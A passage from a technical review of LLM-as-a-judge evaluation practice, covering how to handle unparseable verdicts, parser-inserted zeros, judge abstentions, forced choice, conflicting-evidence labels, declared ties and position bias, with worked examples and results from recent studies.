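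Without any assumption about the missing verdicts, the range of possible results may be too wide to answer the question. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a judge's earlier verdicts in a conversation influence its next one. Twelve models gave yes-or-no verdicts on code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after a series of earlier verdicts. The parser could not read 7.09% of the replies, and the rate was higher in fresh conversations (9.71%) than after earlier verdicts (6.29% to 7.38%). Among the readable replies, the average effect was −0.17 standard deviations. Filling in the missing verdicts in the two most extreme ways gave average effects of −0.025 and −0.32.

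The effect keeps its sign, but it could be almost zero or nearly twice the reported size. Temkit considers both extremes implausible, which seems right, because every unreadable reply would have to push the result in the same direction. Still, the acceptable share of missing verdicts depends on the size of the difference that the evaluator wants to detect. Missing 7% of verdicts would barely matter to a benchmark on which two models differ by 30 points, but it matters a great deal to an effect this small.

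### When the ranking depends on the rule

Suppose a judge grades 100 answers from each of two models. Model X gets 64 passes, 16 fails and 20 missing verdicts. Model Y gets 75 passes, 25 fails and no missing verdicts.

| Treatment | Model X | Model Y | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | 80% | 75% | X |
| Count as fail | 64% | 75% | Y |
| Substitute half a point | 74% | 75% | Y |
| Worst-case bounds | 64% to 84% | 75% | Undetermined |

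The bounds show that these verdicts can't settle the order, but the evaluator can make the question more precise. X draws level with Y if 11 of its 20 missing answers would have passed, and moves ahead with 12. The ranking therefore depends on whether the missing answers would pass more than 55% of the time. The judge passed 80% of the answers from X that it did grade, so X would be ahead if the gaps came from an outage. If they came from refusals to grade harmful answers, Y would probably be ahead. Having a person read 20 answers would replace the guess with data. (The bounds account only for the missing verdicts. With 100 answers per model, chance in the selection of questions could also produce a gap of five or ten points.)

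A reversal of this kind occurred in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, in which two judges each graded seven systems' answers to questions about medicines. DrugClaw's graph mode, which wrote long prose, received unreadable verdicts on about half of its answers. The headline measure gives 40% weight to the judge's score and 60% to citation quality. Under the main judge, graph mode ranked first at 0.632 when the unreadable verdicts were dropped, but third at 0.504 when they were counted as "No", behind DrugClaw's plainer linear mode at 0.548 and GPT-5 without added tools at 0.513. The second judge produced the same reversal.

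The study concludes that DrugClaw stays in first place under either rule. This is true of the system as a whole, because linear mode takes over the lead, but the combined measure dilutes the effect of unreadable verdicts. The published figures imply that linear mode's score from the main judge falls from 0.656 to about 0.46 when those verdicts count as "No", which puts it level with DeepEvidence, a rival system that lost almost no verdicts. The lead in judged correctness therefore depends on what linear mode's missing verdicts would have been, although the lead in citation quality does not. For graph mode, worst-case bounds on the judge's score would run from about 0.36 to 0.83, which is too wide to rank it.

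Reversals can also occur with smaller differences. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026) tested models on Bazi, a traditional Chinese system of fortune-telling. When invalid responses counted as wrong, Kimi-K3 came first, GLM-5.3 second and Qwen3.8-Max third. When they were excluded, Qwen3.8-Max came first. The study keeps the stricter ranking as its main result because the other includes only requests that completed successfully. But if some requests failed in transit, the stricter ranking partly reflects connection reliability.

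### When the parser writes a zero

Some pipelines substitute a value before the evaluator has considered how to handle a missing verdict. *RoPoLL*, by Acharya and colleagues, describes parsers that record a zero for every attribute when a judge refuses, omits a field or returns malformed text. On a scale from 0 to 4, this gives a formatting error the same score as the worst possible answer. On the scale used for HelpSteer 3, where positive and negative numbers show which of two answers is better, the zero looks like a verdict of no preference.

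Suppose three judges would each give an answer 3 out of 4, but the parser can't read the third reply, so its score is recorded as 0. This lowers the mean from 3 to 2. The median is still 3, and leaving out the failed score also gives a mean of 3.

Acharya and colleagues derive a general formula for the bias of the mean:

bias = (1/N) × the sum over all judges of αᵢ(μᵢ − y).

N is the number of judges, αᵢ is the chance that judge i fails, μᵢ is the average score recorded when it does, and y is the true score. The formula assumes that working judges are right on average. If every judge fails 10% of the time and the parser records 0 for an answer whose true score is 3, the bias is −0.3, whether the panel has three judges or thirty. Adding judges averages out random errors but does not remove the bias caused by recording failures as zeros.

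Acharya and colleagues also argue that the mean's bias is unbounded, which their abstract for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference attributes to "even a single corrupted judge". In the proof, one faulty judge's false score moves further from the truth as the panel grows, so averaging over more judges never removes the error. The theorem is correct, but it requires a pipeline that accepts any number as a score. If the software rejects scores outside the range from 0 to K, a false score can be at most K away from the truth, and the bias on each attribute can't exceed K times the average failure rate. On HelpSteer 2, with a scale from 0 to 4 and an average parser failure rate of 0.59%, that limit is 0.024 points.

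Some scores fall outside the permitted scale, so there is good reason to check the range. The lowest score in the HelpSteer 2 data that Acharya and colleagues released is −1. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, 0.6% of the Qwen judge's scores were missing and 8.0% did not match the permitted scale. The study rounded the mismatched scores to fit. A bounded bias can still be large. If judges fail 30% of the time, the limit on a scale from 0 to 4 is 1.2 points.

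#### The geometric median

Acharya and colleagues propose replacing the mean with the geometric median. When each judge gives a single score, this is the ordinary median. When each judge scores several attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, its scores form a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. Software finds it by starting from the mean, recalculating the average with less weight on judges far from the current estimate, and repeating that step until the result barely changes.

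The geometric median is attractive because a minority of faulty judges can't move it arbitrarily far. In a panel of three, if two judges are within distance r of the truth, the geometric median is within about 1.15r of the truth, wherever the third judge is. If two of the three judges are faulty, they can move it anywhere.

The experiments used panels of three open-weight models. The researchers replaced each judge's scores with false ones at rates of up to 50% and compared the mean, the ordinary median of each attribute and the geometric median. They measured the root-mean-square error (RMSE), a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors.

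| False scores | Error of the mean and the geometric median |
|---|---|
| Zero on every attribute | Within about 0.3 of each other |
| Mirror image of the true scores | Within about 0.3 of each other |
| Lowest or highest score at random on each attribute | 1.45 against 1.18 (HelpSteer 2, 30% replaced) |
| Far outside the scale | 4,951 against 9.2 (HelpSteer 2, 40% replaced) |
| True scores plus moderate random noise | The mean is slightly better |

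Scores far outside the scale produced an error of 9.2, which is useless on a scale from 0 to 4, but a well-built panel would catch most of those scores with a range check. The result for random extremes is more persuasive, because those scores are all permitted and the geometric median's error was about 19% lower with the same judges. It also did better than the ordinary median in that test, since a set of scores can look normal on each attribute but be unusual in combination. With no false scores added, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's, so the protection adds little error.

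The first row is the relevant one for parsing failures, and the two rules are close there. Acharya and colleagues say this is because zeros leave the mean roughly unchanged, but their own formula gives a bias of −0.9 when 30% of the scores for an answer worth 3 become zeros. A better explanation is that a panel of three often loses two judges at once. Suppose all three judges would correctly give a 3, and each score has the same independent chance of becoming a zero. Each failure then lowers the mean by one point. The median, which here equals the geometric median, stays exact with one failure but is off by three points with two or more. The median has the smaller RMSE at a failure rate of 10% (0.50 against 0.60), the mean has the smaller RMSE at 30% (1.20 against 1.39), and the two are equal at one in six.

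#### The comparison that is missing

Leaving out the failed scores would work better than both rules in that example. The remaining judges would give exactly 3 on every item except the 2.7% where all three judges failed, and the evaluator would know which items those were.

Acharya and colleagues did not test dropping parsing failures as an alternative to the geometric median. They dropped the judges' real failures when they added no false scores, and replaced them with false scores in every other condition. Their experiments therefore don't show that a panel needs the geometric median to cope with unreadable replies. They name a large test on naturally occurring failures as the most important next step.

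Dropping a judge's score can shift the panel's average when some judges are stricter than others. If three judges typically give 4, 3 and 2 to the same answer, losing the most generous judge's score lowers the average from 3 to 2.5. An evaluator can correct for this by estimating each judge's usual strictness from items that all of them scored. On a pass/fail panel, losing a vote can also change how many votes a majority requires.

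The geometric median remains useful for faults that the parser can't detect. For example, a judge that gives everything the highest score returns readable verdicts, so none would be dropped as unparseable. A sensible pipeline would record unreadable scores as missing, reject numbers outside the scale, and only then consider a robust average of the remaining scores.

### What official guidance covers

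Evaluators looking for an official rule on missing verdicts will find general advice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes practices for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting results. It does not mention scoring failures, but NIST invited readers to point out important practices that the draft omits.

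The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, followed in July with *Best Practice*. The document complements existing guidance and refers readers to the NIST draft for more detail. *Best Practice* advises evaluators to check a judge's output against human judgments on a representative sample, keep the judge's logs, and document how they combine results for each item. It also recommends reading transcripts for formatting errors and refusals, and sorting failures into categories to reveal patterns across runs. Its advice on scoring and debugging does not include a rule for an item whose judge returned no verdict.

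The document endorses preregistration, which means settling the research plan before collecting data. The rule for missing verdicts belongs in that plan. Once evaluators have seen that one model leads if missing verdicts are excluded and the other leads if they count as fails, they can no longer choose between the two rules neutrally. The plan can name the main treatment, commit to publishing the bounds, and require a person to grade the missing items whenever the bounds don't settle which model ranks higher.

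## Abstention by a judge, and whether to force a pass or fail

A timeout usually reveals little about the answer being graded, but an abstention can indicate a gap in the evidence or a flaw in the grading instructions. An evaluator who forbids abstention gets a verdict on every item but loses that information. Whether to forbid it depends on why judges abstain and whether they abstain on the right items.

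### Why a judge might abstain

| Reason | Example | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little evidence | The judge must say whether a code change works but sees only the code | Running the code, or finding a source |
| Conflicting evidence | Two good studies of the same drug disagree | A rule for weighing sources, or a narrower question |
| Ambiguous criterion | The instructions ask for a "concise" answer but set no length | Clearer instructions |
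| Low confidence | The judge passes a long proof on one run and fails it on the next | Repeated judgments, or a stronger judge |
| Lack of competence | A general model grades an answer about a rare disease | A specialist, or a reliable reference answer |

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes facts that the judge doesn't know from evidence that the text doesn't contain. For example, a transcript of an AI agent's work may not show what happened to the files the agent edited, so even a very knowledgeable judge couldn't confirm the result. A judge that can't look anything up has to rely on its prior assumptions, and may mark down a valid method only because it is unfamiliar. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes that an uncertain judge first search the web, and abstain only if it is still uncertain.

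Searching for more evidence helps less when the judge already has good evidence on both sides. The correct verdict may then be that the evidence conflicts, so the judge needs a label for that.

An evaluator has to fix an ambiguous criterion. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an OpenAI rubric that asks a judge to flag signs of political bias in ChatGPT, such as asymmetric coverage. People can reasonably disagree about what counts as asymmetric, but a judge that must give a score has to settle on one reading. Even a clear criterion may not apply to a particular case. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), most abstentions by language-model judges came from one set of dialogues, and nearly all of those concerned whether a chatbot recovered from its errors, a question with no answer if the chatbot made none. On 25 of these dialogues, one judge tended to give "not applicable"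 a higher probability when more of the five human raters had chosen it (a rank correlation of 0.62).

Asking a judge the same question several times can sometimes steady its verdict when its confidence is low, but it can't supply a missing source. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a small model on 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims that fact-checkers have investigated. They gave the model a fixed packet of evidence for each claim, and its verdict matched the dataset's label on 186 claims. When they asked it five times with the evidence in a different order and took the majority verdict, it matched on 196.

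*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) distinguished a judge's lack of competence from a problem with the item being judged. Raters marked an answer "incorrect" if it was too vague to assess, and abstained only if they lacked the medical expertise to judge it. The physicians among them had a reference answer beside each question but still abstained more often as the questions got harder.

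These remedies have little in common, so a log entry that records only "abstained" doesn't tell the evaluator what to do next.

### The case for forcing a verdict

Most evaluations end in a decision, so when a judge abstains, either somebody else has to decide or the software applies its default. Forcing a pass or fail at least leaves the decision to a judge that has read the answer.

A team can get a decision on every item without forcing any judge to guess, as long as it states in advance how it will decide when judges abstain. For example, a release process can hold back any change that lacks two clear passes.

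A better argument for forcing a verdict is that an unsure judge's leaning still carries information. If a judge's leanings are right 60% of the time on the items where it would have abstained, discarding them loses an advantage over a coin toss. Judges also abstain on items that they could have decided. The three-judge panel in *Cherry-pick Override* gave the right verdict on 95 of 100 claims with one-sided evidence when it could answer only "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information". With "conflicting" as a fourth option, it was right on 78, though the second prompt also urged the judges to look for conflict. Pavlíček and colleagues found that a larger model declined to decide far more often than their small one from the same family. The larger model matched the dataset on only 156 claims, and it was no more accurate when it did decide.

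Problems arise when the evaluator counts an unsure judge's leaning as a full vote. Suppose one judge, who is right 95% of the time on a type of item, passes an answer, while two unsure judges, each right 60% of the time, lean towards a fail. If their errors are independent, and passes and fails are equally common, there is an 89% chance that the answer deserves a pass. A majority vote still fails it, and the votes don't show that the majority was unsure. The argument also assumes that the item has a single right verdict.

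The remaining argument against allowing abstention is that judges use it so unevenly that their results are hard to compare. Philipp and colleagues tested nine model judges. Seven abstained on at most 0.51% of evaluations, including two of the strongest, which never abstained. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges that assess images as well as text, added an "N/A" option to its prompt. In one group of tests with deliberately distorted inputs, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL chose it almost half the time, while LLaVA-Critic, a model trained for judging, seldom did. The benchmark left items marked "N/A" out of each judge's score, so the judges were scored on different items.

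Forcing a pass or fail eliminates abstentions, but judges may still lean in different directions when they are unsure, and the evaluator can no longer see where that happens. An evaluator who wants comparable judges has to measure how each one uses the option to abstain.

A judge that rarely abstains isn't necessarily a bad one. The best judge in the medical study, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as well as the physicians did (a kappa of 0.694 against 0.709). But Philipp and colleagues excluded abstentions when they determined the consensus, so every consensus label was "correct" or "incorrect", and agreement with those labels can't show whether a judge abstained on the right cases.

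### What a forced choice leaves out

Some items have more than one defensible verdict. One reader may find a sarcastic remark about a politician toxic, another may not, and a third may think either answer reasonable. If the third reader has to pick one, the record shows that pick as if it were a firm opinion.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compared forced choice with a format in which raters select every option that they find reasonable. They call the selected options a response set. Their model of how opinions turn into forced-choice ratings is

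O = F(Eθ*).

Here θ* gives the share of raters who would endorse each response set on careful reflection. E describes their mistakes, such as lapses of attention, and F describes how they pick one option when they would accept several. O is the resulting distribution of forced choices, which is all the evaluator sees.

Suppose 100 careful raters must say whether a comment is toxic. Thirty accept only "yes", thirty accept only "no", and forty accept either. If a quarter of those forty say "yes" when forced to choose, the evaluator sees 40 votes for "yes" and 60 for "no". A group in which 40 raters are sure of "yes" and 60 are sure of "no" would produce the same votes.

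Guerdan and colleagues prove that this loss is general. Even if raters make no mistakes, forced choices reveal the underlying opinions only when every possible response set has its own option. In the example, a "maybe" option would be enough if the instructions told raters to choose it whenever they find both answers reasonable. In the researchers' simulations, one rating per item in this kind of format was as useful for choosing a judge as three per item without it.

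Forced choice can also make a judge and human raters appear to disagree when they hold the same opinions. Suppose a model judge has the same spread of opinion as the 100 raters, but says "yes" three quarters of the time when it would accept either answer. It then says "yes" 60% of the time, while most of the raters say "no". An evaluator who selects judges by their agreement with human labels would count this difference against the judge.

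Guerdan and colleagues compared five models as judges on Civil Comments, a public dataset of comments with human toxicity ratings. The ratings they could recover combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so they tried several values for the share of people who chose that option but would also have accepted "toxic". At 20% or below, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first on the usual agreement score and was the best judge. At 30%, Sonnet still ranked first on that score, but Mistral Small was the best judge. Sonnet's decisions to allow or block a comment then matched those based on the human ratings 55% of the time, about 34% less often than Mistral Small's, which matched 84% of the time.

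That result depends on a value that the researchers assumed. To support it, they note that two of the judges, Sonnet and Mistral Small, had values of 32% and 44% themselves. The other three were at 11% or lower. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), draws on broader evidence from 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Its largest shortfall was 31%, so the usual shortfall is smaller.

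Guerdan and colleagues also report that forced choice underestimates toxicity. If 5% of the people who chose the combined option would also have accepted "toxic", the estimated share of toxic comments doubles. This partly follows from the method, because letting people select more options can only increase the number who select "toxic". It can also increase the number who select "not toxic". In the example with 100 raters, 70 accept each answer, so the comment is disputed, which the forced votes don't show. Whether a filter should block disputed comments is a policy question, but under forced choice the result depends on which way the unsure raters lean.

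If unsure judges picked at random, their choices would roughly balance out over a large benchmark, but a consistent lean toward pass or fail shifts the pass rate. If 20 items in 100 are ambiguous and a judge passes all of them, the pass rate is ten points higher than if it had passed half. A comparison between two models can still be valid if both have about the same number of ambiguous items, even though their pass rates are wrong.

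### Judges that take a side anyway

An option to express doubt helps only if judges use it. *Cherry-pick Override*, by Haoran Xu of the University of Glasgow, tested whether they do. Each judge read a claim with evidence collected by human annotators and chose one of four labels: supports, refutes, not enough information, or conflicting. The last two both decline to take a side. The test used 285 claims from the AVeriTeC dataset, which labels 150 of them as conflicting, 35 as lacking evidence, 50 as supported and 50 as refuted.

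The prompt strongly encouraged the judges to choose "conflicting". It listed four situations that call for that label, instructed the judges not to reduce a mixed case to "refutes", and gave three worked examples, all labelled "conflicting".

A panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini still took a side on 28 of the 150 claims with conflicting evidence (18.7%). One was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but raised a possible problem for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 96%. Confidence scores were little help in finding such errors, because they averaged 90% on these 28 claims and 93% on the claims with one-sided evidence that the panel judged correctly.

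The label itself made a large difference. Without "conflicting" among the options, the panel took a side on 88.7% of the same claims.

Xu then tested four newer models individually, first with the same prompt and then with a neutral one that only briefly explained each label.

| Judge | Took a side on a conflicting claim: original prompt | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% |
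| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% |

With the neutral wording, all four judges took a side on roughly three in five conflicting claims. An intermediate prompt kept the definition of "conflicting" and the instruction about mixed cases but dropped the list of situations and the examples. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 did about as well with it as with the original prompt. The two open-weight models did worse, with gpt-oss-120b at 61.7% and Mistral Small 4 at 46.7%. Evaluators who add a "conflicting" or "cannot tell" label without explaining it should expect judges to overlook it often.

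The stronger wording in the original prompt probably also leads judges to label more one-sided claims as "conflicting", though the paper is inconsistent about this. One passage reports fewer of these false labels under the neutral prompt, and another reports fewer under the original. The first passage fits the figures better. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly labelled 9% of one-sided claims as conflicting under the original prompt, and the reported change of minus nine points would bring that to zero under the neutral one. If the first passage is right, the original wording prevented 51 wrong verdicts on the 150 conflicting claims and added nine on the 100 one-sided claims.

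Judges also took a side when the evidence was merely thin. The panel did so on 6 of the 35 claims that lacked evidence, and the newer judges on 8.6% to 28.6%.

#### Can the judges see the conflict?

A judge might take a side only because it missed the evidence for the other. To check, Xu showed each judge the same claim and evidence in a fresh conversation and asked whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation. The judge had to quote a passage for each.

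GPT-5.6 Terra found both sides on 29 of the 44 conflicting claims where it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 28 of 45. On one-sided claims that they had judged correctly, they reported both sides only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. These two judges could usually identify the conflict when asked directly, but they may not have noticed it when choosing their verdicts. The check was unreliable for the other two judges, which often found only one side on claims they had themselves labelled conflicting, so Xu drew no conclusion about them.

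Making a judge list the evidence on each side before it decides reduced errors on conflicting claims by 8 to 11 percentage points for three judges, but had no clear effect on Mistral Small 4. GPT-5.6 Terra gave 17 fewer wrong verdicts on conflicting claims but wrongly labelled 11 more one-sided claims "conflicting", so much of its improvement came from using that label more often.

It is still unclear why judges behave like this. Xu cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues that training and benchmarks reward a lucky guess over admitting uncertainty. The argument fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it.

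#### How far to trust the rates

The main weakness is the labels. AVeriTeC doesn't report how well annotators agreed on the conflicting class in particular. Xu planned an independent review, in which two people began by labelling the same 20 claims. One marked three as conflicting and the other marked two, with no claim in common, and the full review never took place. The 18.7% therefore measures departures from the dataset's labels, and nobody has confirmed how many of them are real mistakes. A single reader also found that the wording of 9 of the 20 claims, rather than the evidence, left it unclear what would make them true, often because they lacked a date or relied on a word such as "unfair".

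The samples are small too, especially the 35 claims that lacked evidence. With the same prompt, gpt-oss-120b gave different verdicts on 22% of claims when a different company hosted it. On a second dataset, the four newer judges took a side on 24% to 38% of conflicting claims, but their ranking changed. That dataset joins sentences from before and after Wikipedia edits, so some of its conflicts may only be updates.

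The effect of the wording is more secure than any single rate, because the comparison uses the same claims and labels under both prompts.

### When one judge abstains and two do not

Majority voting can override an abstention, and it did so in 13 of the 27 panel errors with a complete set of votes. In the other 14, all three judges took the same side. One of the panel's errors concerned the claim that waving the British flag will lead to arrest for breach of the peace. One judge noticed a qualification about Northern Ireland and voted "conflicting", but the other two voted "refutes".

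Xu also tried a rule under which a single "conflicting" vote blocks a verdict for either side.

| Result | Majority vote | One "conflicting" vote blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Took a side on a conflicting claim (out of 150) | 28 | 15 |
| Labelled a conflicting claim correctly (out of 150) | 116 | 134 |
| Gave the right verdict on a one-sided claim (out of 100) | 78 | 67 |

The rule avoided 13 errors and lost 11 correct verdicts on a sample in which Xu deliberately included many conflicting claims. AVeriTeC's development set has 500 claims, of which only 38 are conflicting and 427 are supported or refuted. If the same rates held there, the rule would avoid about 3 errors and lose about 47 correct verdicts. It would then be worthwhile only if wrongly taking a side did about 14 times as much harm as withholding a correct verdict.

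That could be true of a check for dangerous medical advice, where a person can read whatever the panel holds back, but it is unlikely to be true of a routine benchmark. A team considering such a rule should first estimate how common conflicting items are in its own data.

### Recording a leaning as well as an abstention

An evaluator can let a judge abstain but still require a reason and a leaning towards pass or fail. The judge first states whether the evidence and instructions settle the question. If they don't, it gives a reason from a fixed list and then says which way it leans. A record might read "abstain; conflicting evidence; leans towards fail".

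The evaluator can then calculate the pass rate with and without the leanings. Suppose a judge passes 60 of 100 answers, fails 25 and abstains on 15. The pass rate among the decided items is 70.6%. If the judge leans towards a pass on ten of the 15, the rate with leanings included is 70%, so the abstentions hardly affect it. If it leans towards a pass on only two, the rate falls to 62%, and the evaluator would know that the 15 items need a closer look.

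Pavlíček and colleagues tested a related arrangement in which separate procedures produce the cautious verdict and the ordinary one. In the cautious procedure, two model roles propose findings with quotations from the evidence, and a third assesses what each quotation establishes. Code then checks the quotations and works out a verdict, or abstains if no finding survives. On its own, this procedure matched the dataset's labels on only 153 to 164 of the 300 claims, because it abstained on almost half. Using the small judge's ordinary verdict wherever the procedure abstained raised the total to 195, compared with 186 for the judge alone. This was no better than asking that judge five times, which cost about the same and gave 196.

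How much weight to give an abstaining judge's leaning toward pass or fail depends on why it abstained. If the judge was unsure, its leaning may be a useful weak vote, and the evaluator can compare past leanings with human verdicts to see how often they were right. If the criterion was ambiguous, the leaning shows only how that judge interpreted the instructions. In either case, the leaning needs its own field, because software that automatically counts leanings as votes is in effect forcing a pass or fail.

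Plain forced choice is still sensible when every item has one correct answer and the judge has a reliable reference to compare it with, as in a mathematics test. If the items call for judgment or the evidence may be incomplete, it is better to ask the judge for a leaning and a reason. The extra output takes little compute, and the evaluator can ignore abstentions later but can't recover them from forced votes.

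### Checking that judges use the option

Some judges almost never abstain even when offered the option, others abstain on items they could have decided, and a change of wording can double the rate at which judges ignore the option. A low abstention rate alone doesn't show whether the items were clear or the judge was guessing.

An evaluator can test whether a judge abstains when it should by planting items that call for abstention. Pavlíček and colleagues did this by removing the relevant evidence and leaving only passages that belonged to other claims. Their judges and the cautious procedure still reached a decision on 7% to 14% of the claims. They didn't treat all of these decisions as errors, because a model may have learned the answer in training. The instructions should therefore state whether the judge may rely on what it learned in training. To test how a judge handles conflicting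 evidence, the evaluator can plant items with a strong source on each side, after checking that human readers agree the sources conflict.

The test also needs clear items, because a judge that always abstained would get every planted item right. The evaluator can then report how often each judge decides when it should abstain and how often it abstains when it could decide. If a judge decides too often, the evaluator should start by improving the instructions, since this made more difference in Xu's experiment than requiring the judge to list the evidence first. If a judge abstains too often, the evaluator can narrow the definition of the abstain label or use the judge's leanings.

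## Ties declared by judges and deadlocks between them

A declared tie is a judge's verdict that two answers are equal, while a deadlock is an even split in the votes, so they need different handling. If one judge votes for answer A and another for answer B, a third vote for either answer breaks the deadlock, but no further vote is needed if both judges declare a tie, because they already agree.

### What a declared tie can mean

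In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) distinguish three kinds of declared tie. A tie may be correct because the answers have the same content. It may be a reasonable response to a difference so slight that people don't reliably see it either. Or it may be a mistake, where the judge failed to choose the better answer.

Instructions meant to remove a bias can also cause mistaken ties. Adding citation-style formatting to one of two otherwise equivalent answers led GPT-5.5 to prefer that answer 85.8% of the time on one dataset. Stricter instructions to ignore citations suppressed this preference, but they also led judges to declare ties on pairs in which the plain answer gave its full reasoning and the one with citations left out a step. Two people had independently preferred the plain answer on 91 of 100 such pairs. The judges still chose a correct answer over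 a wrong one at least 93% of the time, so a check that used only clear errors would have missed the problem.

The remedy that worked was to split the task into two calls. The first rewrote both answers as neutral records, which kept the reasoning and any gaps in it but dropped the citation formatting. The second compared the records. The judges then chose the better plain answer at least 96.5% of the time.

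Judges also differ in how readily they call a tie. Three models compared emotional-support replies for *MindTailor* (2026). Pairs of judges gave the same label on 66% to 76% of all items, and on 82% to 91% of the items where neither called a tie. In roughly half or more of their disagreements, therefore, one judge called a tie and the other named a winner.

Some apparent ties come from the scoring scale rather than from a judge declaring them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge scored each answer separately, and 67% of pairs received identical scores. GPT-5 then compared pairs directly and could declare a tie. On 3,662 pairs that had equal scores but one better answer by the study's reference standard, it named a winner 97.9% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy. An evaluator who needs a ranking should therefore ask for a direct comparison before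 treating equal scores as equal quality.

A quick way to check whether a judge recognises ties is to show it the same answer twice. In *The Format is the Filter* (2026), DeepSeek called a tie on 95.8% of such comparisons. Judges can also call ties too often. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) excluded Falcon 40B partly because it called ties 88.5% of the time, against an average of 3.4% for the judges that were kept.

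### Ties created by swapping the order

Many judges favour whichever answer they see first, or whichever they see second, so evaluators often show each pair in both orders. Under a common rule, an answer wins only if the judge picks it both times, and contradictory verdicts count as a tie.

This rule records a tie whether a judge finds the answers equal, wavers at random or always picks the first answer, so the tie rate depends partly on the judge. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), which compared the relevance of search results, the rule turned between 24% and 45% of pairs into ties. When the verdicts agreed, every judge was right more than 85% of the time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% for the much weaker Llama 3 8B.

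A reversal rate above 50% suggests that position affects a judge's choices. If a judge ignores position and picks answer X with probability p each time, it names different winners in the two orders with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Awuni and colleagues found reversals on 55.4% of pairs across four families of open-weight judges, and on 78.8% for Gemma, so random variation can't be the whole explanation. The judges chose the first answer 77.8% of the time.

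The researchers gave each answer half a point when the verdicts reversed. As they acknowledge, this cancels the effect of position but also discards any real preference on those pairs. Graded verdicts can preserve some of it. *The Format is the Filter* uses a scale from +2 (the first answer is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). If v₁ is the verdict in the original order and v₂ the verdict after the swap, then

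preference = (v₁ − v₂) / 2

position bias = (v₁ + v₂) / 2.

Suppose the judge calls the answer shown first much better in the original order (+2) and slightly better after the swap (+1). It has picked a different winner each time, so the usual rule records a tie. The formulas give a position bias of 1.5 and a preference of 0.5 for the answer that originally came first. The calculation assumes that the grades are evenly spaced, and it is less reliable at the ends of the scale, where a judge can't express a stronger view.

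An evaluator who has only plain verdicts can at least store both verdicts for each pair and give reversals their own code. This separates pairs that the judge called equal twice from pairs on which it contradicted itself.

### Whether to allow ties

Forbidding ties can make position bias worse. In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) showed judges 336 pairs of Chinese–English translations that human raters had judged equal, presenting each pair in both orders. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to pick a winner, it chose the first translation 385 times and the second 287 times, a bias of 14.5%. When ties were allowed, it chose the first 220 times and the second 199 times, and declared 253 ties.

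The paper reports the new bias as 3.1%, which is the difference divided by all 672 verdicts. Under the paper's definition, which counts only verdicts that named a winner, the bias is 5.0%, still a large improvement.

Qwen3-Next-80B's position bias also nearly vanished, going from 8.0% towards the second translation to 0.6% towards the first. But it called only 32 ties, too few to account for the change even if every one had replaced a vote for the second translation. Either offering a tie changed some of its other verdicts, or chance played a part. Two other judges had almost no position bias to begin with.

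The wording of the prompt can greatly change how often a judge declares a tie. On the same 336 pairs, Gemini's tie rate was 12.4%, 21.3% or 37.6% under three versions of the prompt, although all three allowed ties and warned against position bias. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate varied less, from 28.9% to 32.6%. The position test appears to have used the version that gave Gemini the most ties, since its 253 ties out of 672 also come to 37.6%. Gemini's position bias might have fallen less with another prompt.

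Allowing ties is the better default for pairwise comparison because some pairs are equal. The evaluator should settle the wording of the tie option before comparing any models, and check the judges' tie rate against human verdicts.

### Weighing ties against wins

When a judge can declare ties, a simple vote count discards useful information. If an evaluator asks one judge for twelve verdicts on the same pair, answer A may get 5 wins, 3 ties and 4 losses, or 9 wins, 3 ties and no losses. A wins the vote in both cases, but the first result is much weaker evidence that A is better.

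Dadkhahi and colleagues replace the vote with a statistical model adapted from Bradley–Terry–Davidson, a standard method for paired comparisons with ties. It uses two features of the count:

s = ½ log[(wins + 1) / (losses + 1)]

t = log[(ties + 1) / (votes + 1)].

The first measures how far one answer is ahead, and the second how common ties are. Adding 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The model then turns the features into probabilities that human raters would call the pair a win, a tie or a loss:

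P(win) = e^u / Z, P(tie) = e^η / Z, P(loss) = e^(−u) / Z,

where u = βs, η = η₀ + γt, and Z is the sum of the three numerators. The parameter β sets how much a lead counts, η₀ sets the baseline for ties, and γ sets how much weight the judge's own ties receive. The researchers fit all three on a small set of pairs with known labels.

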